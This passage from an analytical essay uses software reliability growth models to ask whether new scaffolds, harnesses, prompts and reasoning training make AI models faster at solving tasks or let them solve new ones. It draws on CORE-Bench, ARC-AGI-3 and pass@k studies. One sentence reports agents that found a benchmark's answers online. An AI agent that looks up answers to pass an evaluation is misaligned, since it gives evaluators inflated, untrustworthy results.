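*Software Reliability Growth Modeling Based on Fault Count Increment* (Aggrawal, Anand and Shahid, 2022) holds the total number of faults fixed until developers start adding features. After that, the total grows exponentially, linearly, or in proportion to the faults found so far, and the detection rate can change at the same time. This is a reasonable template for modeling reasoning training, which can make new tasks reachable and old ones easier.

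The fit is less convincing. Aggrawal and colleagues used a record of 1,301 faults that testers found in a radar system over 35 months, and all three versions of the model had an R-square above 0.99. But their table of estimates doesn't give a date for the change. Taken at face value, the estimates for the straight-line version imply a total of about 4,200 faults by the last month and over 600 discoveries a month, while the record averages 37 faults a month. The published values may contain an error, so the model's structure is more useful than its estimates.

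Multi-release models separate faults left over from the previous release from faults introduced with the new features. Reasoning training fits this description when a developer publishes the retrained weights as a new version. Some tasks were within reach of the old weights but had not yet been solved, and others are within reach only of the new weights. If retraining raised the rate to 0.2 for the five leftover tasks in the example and added 60 tasks with a rate of 0.05, evaluators would expect a count of 123 by day 70.

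That is only two more than the total shift alone would give. Evaluators would have to estimate the size of the new stock and two detection rates from the same ten days of data, and quite different combinations of these values would fit about equally well.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which adds no tools and changes no weights, has no obvious counterpart among these models. A natural first guess is that it shifts the detection rate only for tasks that take several steps, but experiments would need to test this.

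### How the budget draws the line

*Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) considers a project that adopts new tools or techniques partway through testing. It represents the benefit as an additional fraction of faults detected. If the fraction applies to the 95 faults in the example, an extra 4 percent brings the count to about 99, which a faster search for the original 100 could explain. An extra 10 percent brings it to about 105, which requires a total above 100. The model does not need to distinguish the two cases, because a project manager comparing costs cares only about how many more faults the tool finds.

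They describe the extra faults as ones that earlier manual testing did not easily expose. "Not easily" refers to a low detection rate, so whether manual testing would have missed these faults entirely depends on how long the testers would have continued.

The same is true of repeated attempts at a task. Suppose a model solves a task once in a million attempts on average. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is 0.1 percent. If a new prompt raises the success probability to one in a hundred, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a success. With 60 such tasks and 1,000 attempts at each, evaluators would expect the model to solve none with the old prompt and all 60 with the new one. They would naturally conclude that the new prompt had made 60 more tasks solvable.

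Evaluators who allowed three million attempts per task would expect to solve 57 of the 60 with the old prompt. For them, the new prompt would be much faster but would not increase the number of tasks solved.

The second group is right under the strict definition, which counts any task with a success probability above zero as reachable, but that definition isn't much use here. A language model draws one token at a time from a probability distribution, and unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely tokens, every answer that fits within the length limit has some chance of appearing. The reachable total for written answers would then be nearly the whole test set, mostly made up of tasks the model would solve only by luck, after more attempts than anyone could practically run.

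Some total shifts are real even with an unlimited budget. If a task requires changing a file on a computer that the model can't access, the model's probability of success is exactly zero until someone provides a tool. Scaffolds can therefore produce total shifts in the strict sense, while methods that only change the probabilities of written answers generally can't.

For any realistic budget, though, evaluators can't tell from the growth curve whether a probability is zero or just very small. If the extra 60 tasks in the example were always reachable, but with a detection rate of one in a million per day, evaluators would expect to have found 0.004 of them by day 60. If the new method then raises the rate for these tasks to 0.05 and leaves the other tasks alone, the expected count on day 70 is 120.6, the same as for the shift in the total.

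The rate shift doesn't have to be selective. Suppose 100 tasks have a success probability of 5 percent, 40 have a probability of 0.02 percent, and a new method multiplies every probability by ten. With 1,000 attempts per task, the expected number solved rises from 107 to 135. All the gain comes from the 40 hard tasks, because the old method had already solved the easy ones. With 10,000 attempts per task, the expected number rises from 135 to 140, so the measured jump shrinks from about 27 tasks to about 5, even though the model, tasks and methods are the same.

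Software testers face this ambiguity too. In their work on code coverage, Chen and colleagues argue that each testing technique can reveal only some faults, and that growth models overestimate reliability when testers keep using a technique past its saturation point. In a simulated program, the Goel-Okumoto model overestimated reliability by about a third, and adjusting the data removed the error. In an autopilot program with 30 faults, the worst estimate was double the observed reliability, a 100 percent error that the adjustment reduced only to 84 percent.

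But Chen and colleagues drew the test inputs and the inputs for measuring actual reliability from the same operational profile. If the remaining faults caused failures during the measurement, the same kind of testing could eventually have found them. So these experiments are better evidence that some faults take very long to appear than that this kind of testing could not find them.

Huang and Lyu report a real case that is just as hard to classify. Testers removed 136 faults from a command-and-control system in 21 weeks, and the total had reached 188 after three and a half years of testing. The totals alone don't show whether the original tests would eventually have exposed the 52 later faults or whether those faults needed inputs that the tests never included.

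The choice of budget matters most when the people who evaluate a model and the people who use it have different resources. An evaluator who stops at 1,000 attempts would classify the one-in-a-million tasks as out of reach. Someone who can make a million attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving any one of them with the old method.

A detection rate can therefore represent a new elicitation method, provided that different tasks can have different rates. The curve becomes a sum of Goel-Okumoto curves, one for each group of tasks, and it jumps when the rate for a large group rises from negligible to substantial. This works equally well whether the old rate was tiny or zero. However, the model needs the size of that group, and in the example we would expect the first 60 days of testing to find 0.004 of its 60 members.

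## Do new prompts and agent scaffolds speed up discovery or make new tasks solvable?

A new prompt or scaffold can raise a model's score a lot without any retraining. One example comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models and scaffolds on the same benchmarks, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78 percent with a newer one, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

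### What one attempt per task leaves open

The leaderboard pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list exact scores of 42.22 and 77.78 percent, consistent with 19 and 35 tasks out of 45. If the model with CORE-Agent had the same 42 percent chance on every task, three attempts at each would solve about 81 percent of them, enough for the old scaffold to match the new one. That would be a rate shift. If the model instead always solved the same 19 tasks and never solved the other 26, more attempts would not have helped, and Claude Code would have made at least 16 new tasks solvable, which is a total shift.

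A single-attempt score is the average chance of success across tasks, which is 42 percent in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, evaluators would have to run the old scaffold many times on each task and see whether the number of tasks solved at least once kept rising.

Higher spending doesn't seem to explain the gain. The leaderboard lists the CORE-Agent run at $169 and the Claude Code run at $87, although these costs ignore savings from caching, according to its benchmark page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

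The effect also depended on the model. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44 to 62 percent and Sonnet 4 from 33 to 47, but lowered Opus 4.1 from 51 to 42. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models and get in the way of stronger ones. If the first explanation is right, part of the jump came from training, and the scaffold only revealed it. Either way, an analyst can't assume that a scaffold's effect on one model applies to the next.

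A further jump, from 78 to 95 percent, came from correcting the benchmark, not from elicitation. The team found that the automatic checker had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, and they removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. Many of these errors had gone unnoticed while agents were scoring around 20 percent. A growth curve fitted to the uncorrected scores would have leveled off too early.

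Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared scaffolds more widely, with 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small set of real software bugs. These comparisons measure overall accuracy, so they also don't show whether the scaffolds sped up discovery or made new tasks solvable.

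Agent logs from three benchmarks record an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. Restoring a required file that was always missing increases the total number of solvable tasks, while fixing a browser that crashes at random only speeds up discovery on tasks that were already solvable. The logs also include eight cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online, which would inflate a count of solved tasks.

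### Chain of thought and other cheap gains

Chain-of-thought prompting was an early example of this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of puzzle games, describes it as an outside harness for GPT-3 that OpenAI later developed into a model, o1. The paper predicts that other harness ideas will also move into models if they are general enough.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared chain of thought and other techniques by estimating how much more training compute a model would have needed to make the same benchmark gain without each one. For chain of thought, they estimated more than nine times as much on many benchmarks. The technique requires no extra training but makes the model about ten times as expensive to run. They took these figures from other researchers' results and say they don't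 have high confidence in any single estimate.

The measure is based on benchmark scores, so it can't separate a rate shift from a total shift. The running cost does provide a baseline, because one chain-of-thought answer costs about as much as ten direct attempts. If direct prompting succeeds 10 percent of the time on a task, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, so chain of thought has to succeed more than 65 percent of the time to find the task at lower cost. If direct prompting succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that threshold falls to 1 percent.

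One technique in the survey can't make new tasks solvable because of how it is designed. A verifier, a model trained to judge answers, rates 100 solutions that another model has written for a math problem and submits the one it rates highest. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this is worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. But the verifier can only choose among answers the other model has already produced, so it raises the score a lot without adding any task to those solved at least once in the 100 attempts.

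Tools can do more, because a search engine can supply facts that aren't in the model's weights. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, math and dates. But the developers also fine-tuned the model to use the tools, with about 0.1 percent of the original training compute, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation with fixed weights.

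### More attempts or a better harness?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the kind of comparison that CORE-Bench lacks. In harness evolution, a model reads the records of earlier runs and rewrites the prompts, tools and control code for the next ones. Earlier studies had credited the resulting gains to better harnesses. Wang and colleagues asked how much an agent would gain by spending the same budget on more attempts with the old harness.

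They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and started from a minimal harness whose only tool was the command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once when the agents could check their work with the benchmark's own tests.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 69.9 | 75.9 | 56.9 |
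| Five independent attempts, original harness | 84.8 | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| Five attempts, each informed by the last, original harness | 90.4 | 93.3 | 77.6 |
| Five attempts, revising one harness for all tasks | 83.2 | 89.3 | 64.6 |
| Five attempts, revising a separate harness for each task | 89.9 | 88.8 | 78.2 |

With five attempts, the original harness achieved most of the gain that the revised harnesses showed over a single attempt. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes largely from trying repeatedly. They also evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, chose the best version using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average single-attempt score on those 34 tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the harness evolved.

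The repeated attempts also allow a crude growth curve, which Wang and colleagues don't fit. For Opus 4.6, the first two rows fit a curve with an 82 percent chance of success on every reachable task and a ceiling of 84.8 percent. According to that curve, five attempts are enough to solve every reachable task. But when each new attempt could draw on the last one, with the harness unchanged, the model reached 90.4 percent, about five tasks above the ceiling.

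That could mean feedback made five more tasks solvable, but a few hard tasks with a 2 percent chance of being solved each would produce the same result. Several hundred independent attempts at the unsolved tasks would be a much better test.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a basic command line is enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. If so, the large total shift on this benchmark came with the first tool, and later revisions could add little.

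They got a different result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. Agents play without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it takes compared with people, so it can rise even if the agent completes no new levels. When the models could rewrite their memory, skills and tools during play, Claude Opus 4.8's average score over 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The lower scores are from the unmodified harness, which had the same budget of 2,000 actions.

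Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to both greater efficiency and a larger set of solvable games. Some individual games seem to support this. On tr87, for example, Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.6 to 100. But the same model scored 71.4 on tr87 with plain Claude Code, so it could already do most of that game without a revised harness. The two unmodified harnesses had nearly equal averages, 43.3 and 44.3, but did well on different games. Taking the better score on each game would give an average of 57.2.

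By that estimate, existing harnesses could have produced about 14 of the 34 points that Opus 4.8 gained, though at twice the budget and with some help from lucky runs. The other 20 points are better evidence that the new tools mattered. Still, a low score with one harness is weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent on its Provider Adapter harness. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, so the fairest comparisons are within each row of this table.

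| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in which parts of its history the model receives. The Standard harness provides earlier observations and the model's visible replies, but not its hidden reasoning, and drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. Its instructions include a note that the model can write down anything worth keeping. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management system, which returns the hidden reasoning to the model and replaces old turns with a summary.

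This may explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. A model without private reasoning may include more reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, so this is a guess.

Part of the gain is speed. Across all reasoning settings, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and setting on both harnesses. On these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times faster than the Standard runs. For the combinations that Astra solved only with the adapter, the scores don't show whether more attempts on the Standard harness would have worked.

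OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and summaries, while output tokens fell by a factor of six. OpenAI sells the service that provides both settings, so it has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra point the same way.

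### When a lost fact can't be recovered

An experiment with made-up tasks shows how one change of harness can cause either kind of shift. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) had models learn a fact early in an episode and use it later to choose among ten options. The harness dropped the turns containing the fact before the model needed it, and the model could look it up again in only some episodes.

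With the full history, a small OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes of each type. With the shortened history, it still got all 200 right when it could look the fact up, but used 31 percent more tokens on the lookup and the final choice. When it couldn't look the fact up, it got 15 of 200 right, about what guessing would give. Restoring the full history saves tokens when the model can look the fact up, and makes the task solvable when it can't.

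Repeated attempts, the usual way to tell a rate shift from a total shift, would be misleading here. A model that succeeds 15 times in 200 would choose correctly at least once in about 54 percent of episodes if it had ten attempts at each, and a count of first successes would treat all of those episodes as solved. The experiment would then look like a rate shift. Claude-haiku-5-5, a small Anthropic model, never picked an option after losing the fact and scored 0 out of 200, which would look like a total shift even though both models had lost the same information. Repeated attempts are a good test only if guessing rarely succeeds, as in most programming tasks, or if the evaluator subtracts the successes expected from guessing.

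The games in ARC-AGI-3 probably contain both facts that an agent can rediscover after forgetting them and facts that it can't. An agent that forgets a rule can often relearn it by experiment, but the extra actions lower its score. It may be unable to recover what it worked out about an earlier state of the game.

### How often do published evaluations state the method?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent spread widely, including through the outlet's own coverage. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, so anyone who plotted the mixed pair would have credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

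In that case a careful reader could find out which harness produced each score, but usually that isn't possible. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to check 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Of the abstracts on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2 percent state whether it was on. Of the full texts on such models, 21.2 percent do, though they could obtain full texts for only about a quarter of the papers.

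Researchers report some settings much more often than others. About 72 percent of the full texts describe the prompting strategy, but when the model can use tools, only 5.6 percent say whether it had access to any. Only 1.18 percent give every setting that applies. These are mostly academic studies of particular uses, so the figures may not hold for AI companies' own reports.

For a change-point model, the missing dates are as serious a problem as the missing settings. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts report when the researchers ran the evaluation. Without the date and the method, an analyst can't tell whether a score belongs before or after a change-point, and could easily mistake a mixture of methods for gradual improvement.

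### Many small improvements or a few large jumps?

Improvement could also be gradual. Davidson and colleagues examined 14 techniques and found that most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many groups can develop them, and researchers have combined several for a larger benefit. If new techniques arrive every few weeks and each helps a little, a model with a steadily growing total, as in imperfect-debugging models, would describe progress better than one with a change-point.

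Small gains can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that an evaluation that falls 10 percent short on each of nine settings would capture only 39 percent of what the model can do. Conversely, nine improvements of about 11 percent each would raise the measured result 2.6-fold, though none would stand out. They also build an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, in which nine downgrades lower a score from 80.8 to 9.9 percent. The losses in this example are uneven, with the scaffold and the tools accounting for about half of the decline on a logarithmic scale. The example is only a rough guide, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also involve a change of model.

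The case for steady accumulation is weakest where it assumes that the gains multiply. Lencevicius examined this assumption by changing the ARC-AGI-3 harness one part at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The Standard harness scored 63 points lower than the Provider Adapter. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them closed 86 percent of the gap with the harness's invitation to take notes left in, and 43 percent with it removed. Without the invitation, returning the hidden reasoning closed the remaining 57 percent.

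Inviting the model to take notes added about 27 points when it couldn't see its old reasoning. Once the summaries and notes were in place, access to the hidden reasoning added only about 9 more. Notes and retained reasoning seem to help in much the same way, so whichever is added first probably accounts for most of the gain. Only one run was counted per game and configuration, so the exact shares could easily change. Lencevicius also cites a competitor who added layers to another ARC-AGI-3 harness one by one and found that almost none beat the baseline.

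These results are consistent with most changes doing little and a few removing an obstacle that blocked many tasks at once, such as a missing tool or lost memory. The CORE-Bench and Astra results, each a gain of about 36 points with the same model and reasoning setting, are hard to explain by small prompt refinements. But published cases probably overstate how common such jumps are, because people rarely announce a scaffold that adds one point.

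Several improvements can also look like one jump if they are tested only together. The Provider Adapter introduced summaries and retained reasoning at the same time, so Astra's scores show a single step. If OpenAI and ARC Prize had introduced the two features months apart and tested after each, the scores would have shown two smaller steps, and their sizes would have depended on which feature came first.

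## Does training a model to reason speed up discovery or make new tasks solvable?

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, so it could plausibly do more than a new prompt or scaffold. The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often raises single-attempt scores a lot, but researchers disagree about whether it also enables a model to solve problems that the base model couldn't. Their experiments are unusually useful for this question because they give both models dozens or hundreds of attempts at each problem.

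### Pass@k as a discovery curve

These experiments measure pass@k, the average chance of solving a task within k attempts. A task with success probability p on each attempt contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to this average. Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts.

They could make k attempts and record whether any worked, but the result would be noisy. It is better to make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Evaluators then work out how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include a success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) ways to choose only failures, so the estimate is

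1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, every selection includes a success, so the estimate is 1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, which comes from earlier work on code generation.

With ten attempts and two successes, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 20 percent into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67 percent, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average. The first formula is unbiased because any k of the n attempts are a fair trial of k attempts, so averaging over all the selections gives the right expected value.

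Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve. At that point k equals n, so only one selection is possible and the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1. The right-hand end of each curve, which matters most in this dispute, is therefore the noisiest.

Pass@k plotted against k is a growth curve with attempts as the unit of effort. One more attempt raises it by the average of p(1 − p)^k over tasks. This increase is the equivalent of the intensity in a reliability growth model. Most of the gains come from easy tasks at first and from hard tasks later.

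Brown and co-authors (2024) and Schaeffer and co-authors (2025) studied how success grows with repeated sampling. The pattern of growth depends on the mix of tasks. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent takes about ten times as many attempts. If every task had a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, the same cut would take only three or four more attempts.

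Real curves can also keep rising over many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 10 percent of olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set in one attempt and 69 percent within 256. A Goel-Okumoto curve through those two points would reach 64 percent after 16 attempts and level off by 64 attempts. The actual scores were 39 percent after 16 attempts and 58 percent after 64.

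### How the curves can cross

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of ten tasks on any attempt. After training, it solves six of them half the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 2 to 30 percent, but pass@256 falls from about 99 to 60 percent. The trained model has the higher pass rate for up to 45 attempts per task, after which the base model does.

In the growth curve, the detection rate rises about 34-fold for six tasks and falls to zero for the other four, so the total number of reachable tasks drops from ten to six. None of the jumps considered so far lowered this total.

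The cumulative count can't fall, because solved tasks stay counted. If evaluators make ten attempts per task before training and ten after, the expected count rises from 1.8 to 6.7. Twenty attempts per task with the base model would give only 3.3, so the training looks very successful. The curve then stays flat at 6.7, even though evaluators would eventually solve the other three tasks if they went back to the base model. An analyst would probably conclude from the flat curve that there was nothing left to find.

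### The evidence for faster discovery

Yue and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. For math, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME, an American high-school competition. They also ran tests on coding and on math problems with pictures. On the hardest math problems, they allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

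The trained models were better with few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then generally moved ahead. On the Minerva math set, the largest base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and tested it on 821 others. Zhou reports the same kind of experiment with three training runs. Zhou's scores for the base model and one run match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, so it seems safest not to treat this as an independent replication. But Zhou gives the intermediate points, which show how the advantage changes with the number of attempts. The last column is interpolated from the base model's scores and doesn't appear in the paper.

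| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training | Attempts the base model needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | about 5 |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | about 13 |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | about 35 |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | about 90 |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | about 230 |

If training multiplied every task's detection rate by the same number, r, k attempts with the trained model would be equivalent to r times k attempts with the base model, for every k. In the table, the multiplier falls from about 5 at one attempt to 1.4 at 64, and it is slightly below 1 at 256. So a change-point model with one rate before training and one after can't describe these results. Training must have raised the detection rate much more for some tasks than for others, and it probably lowered the rate for some.

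The lists of solved problems suggest the same thing. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled ones the base model already tended to give. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems.

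They also tested a model trained on worked solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. Its curve stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more likely.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning makes few new problems solvable than that it makes models lose the ability to solve old ones. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on Omni-MATH. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 69.1 percent and the trained models solved between 67.0 and 69.7 percent, with three slightly ahead of the base model and three slightly behind. All six were slightly ahead on MATH500, an easier set. The best evidence of losses comes from longer training. Between 150 and 450 training steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH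 rose from 25.1 to 28.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9 percent, a loss of about 36 problems.

### How training could lose rare solutions

The training algorithm may explain these losses. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then makes the above-average attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, none is above average, and the problem contributes nothing to that training step. This happens 85 percent of the time for a problem with a 2 percent success rate, and 98 percent of the time at 0.2 percent.

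Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the shared weights. Zhou argues that the model can lose a rare solution this way before training has rewarded it often enough. The risk is greatest for problems that the base model solves less than 10 percent of the time but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

To test this idea, Zhou made eight attempts at each training problem with the base model. If none succeeded, the training penalized the model for drifting from the base model on that problem, instead of applying the usual reward. Pass@1 was 29.0 percent with this method and 25.1 percent with ordinary training, and pass@256 was 73.0 percent and 68.3 percent, respectively.

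This supports the explanation, but Zhou's breakdown by type of problem is hard to interpret. One table gives an average of 654 lost problems in the at-risk group, while another gives 201 for all problems together, so these can't both be counts from the same set.

The 73.0 percent is also higher than the base model's 69.1, although Zhou doesn't claim that the method finds solutions the base model lacked. If training raises the success rate per attempt from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of a solution within 256 attempts rises from 23 to 92 percent. So a trained model can beat its base model at a large, fixed number of attempts just by succeeding more often on tasks the base model could already solve.

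### Can training reach new tasks?

Liu, Diao and co-workers argue in *ProRL* (2025) that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning does let models solve new problems. The control seems to matter, since longer training made pass@256 worse in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But they stopped those runs at 450 steps, and they leave open whether much more training would eventually put the trained model ahead.

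In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) supplemented reinforcement learning with a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times and picked 20 problems that it could barely solve or had just failed to solve. They trained the model on the teacher's solutions to these, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

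The new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with large changes in both directions. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a problem, the new method solved 226. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, which implies that the trained models also failed in 38 cases that their base models had solved.

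These numbers may be unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper's count is 86. A DeepSeek model already trained to reason solved none of AIME 2024 in one attempt and 17 percent within 256, while the older Qwen2.5-7B solved 40 percent. The DeepSeek model's low scores may mean that the evaluation cut off long answers or misread their format. If so, some of the measured gain could come from training the model to present its answers properly.

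Even if the numbers are right, they don't conflict much with Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues already thought could make new problems solvable. Cai and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, because their training used no teacher. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it on 200 questions. They then made 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds of searching on the questions that allowed it. The test included bridge questions, such as asking for the nationality of a film's director, which need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. It also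 included comparison questions, which need two separate searches, and math problems, which the training didn't cover.

| Type of problem (100 each) | Solved by base model | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Math | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Judging by the math row, about six problems in a hundred change status by luck alone. If each change were a coin flip, a result at least as favorable as five gains and one loss would happen about 11 percent of the time. Combining the two types of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a result at least that favorable would happen about 2 percent of the time. However, pooling them after seeing the results makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

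On bridge questions, the curves also cross in the opposite direction to those of Yue and colleagues. The base model was slightly better with one attempt, at 36 percent against 34, and the trained model was better from about four attempts onward. A system can therefore get worse with few attempts while the set of tasks it can eventually solve grows. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this result.

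Fine-tuning the same base model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions reduced the number of bridge questions solved to 73, so exposure to the training questions doesn't explain the gain. The drop also shows that training on worked solutions doesn't always expand the set of questions a model can solve.

Zhai and colleagues describe the newly solved questions as ones the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts, which 64 attempts can't establish. If the model has a 1 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt, it fails all 64 attempts 53 percent of the time. Their explanation is that training shifted probability toward strategies the base model already had, which sounds more like a rate shift for questions with very low initial rates.

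*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern for Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. These pass@64 scores match solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems, so the whole decline may come from one problem. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that training "finds essentially no problems it couldn't" already solve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on math seems mostly to speed up discovery, with some losses. The evidence that training makes new tasks solvable is better when training adds a teacher or lets the model interact with tools, but the gains without a teacher are small. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger training runs at leading AI companies.

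### Elicitation or creation?

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that researchers should stop asking whether reinforcement learning as such creates capabilities. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets, including those for sampling and search. They call training capability elicitation if it makes those behaviors more reliable, and capability creation if it changes which behaviors are accessible. The definition has a practical limit because almost every behavior would count if it included anything the model could possibly produce. The strict definition of the reachable total has the same problem.

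Their argument starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers but penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty and R(y) is the reward for answer y, the best possible new distribution is

q(y) ∝ p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β),

where p0(y) is the base model's probability of giving that answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). A factor of 49 would take a task from a 2 percent chance to an even one. The same factor would take a one-in-a-million task only to about one in 20,000, and a task with no chance at all would stay at zero.

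This ideal update never makes a correct answer less likely, so it can't explain the four lost tasks in the crossing example. Zhou makes the same point and attributes such losses to the limited number of attempts in each training step.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations. The last column translates them into growth-curve terms, which they don't use.

| Situation | What the base model can do | What training has to do | Growth-curve equivalent |
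|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produce the behavior regularly | Make it more consistent | Small rate shift |
| Tail reweighting | Succeed rarely, but within a large sampling budget | Make rare successes common | Large rate shift |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Succeed only through a series of unlikely steps | Change how the model produces attempts, for example with search or tools | Total shift at realistic budgets |
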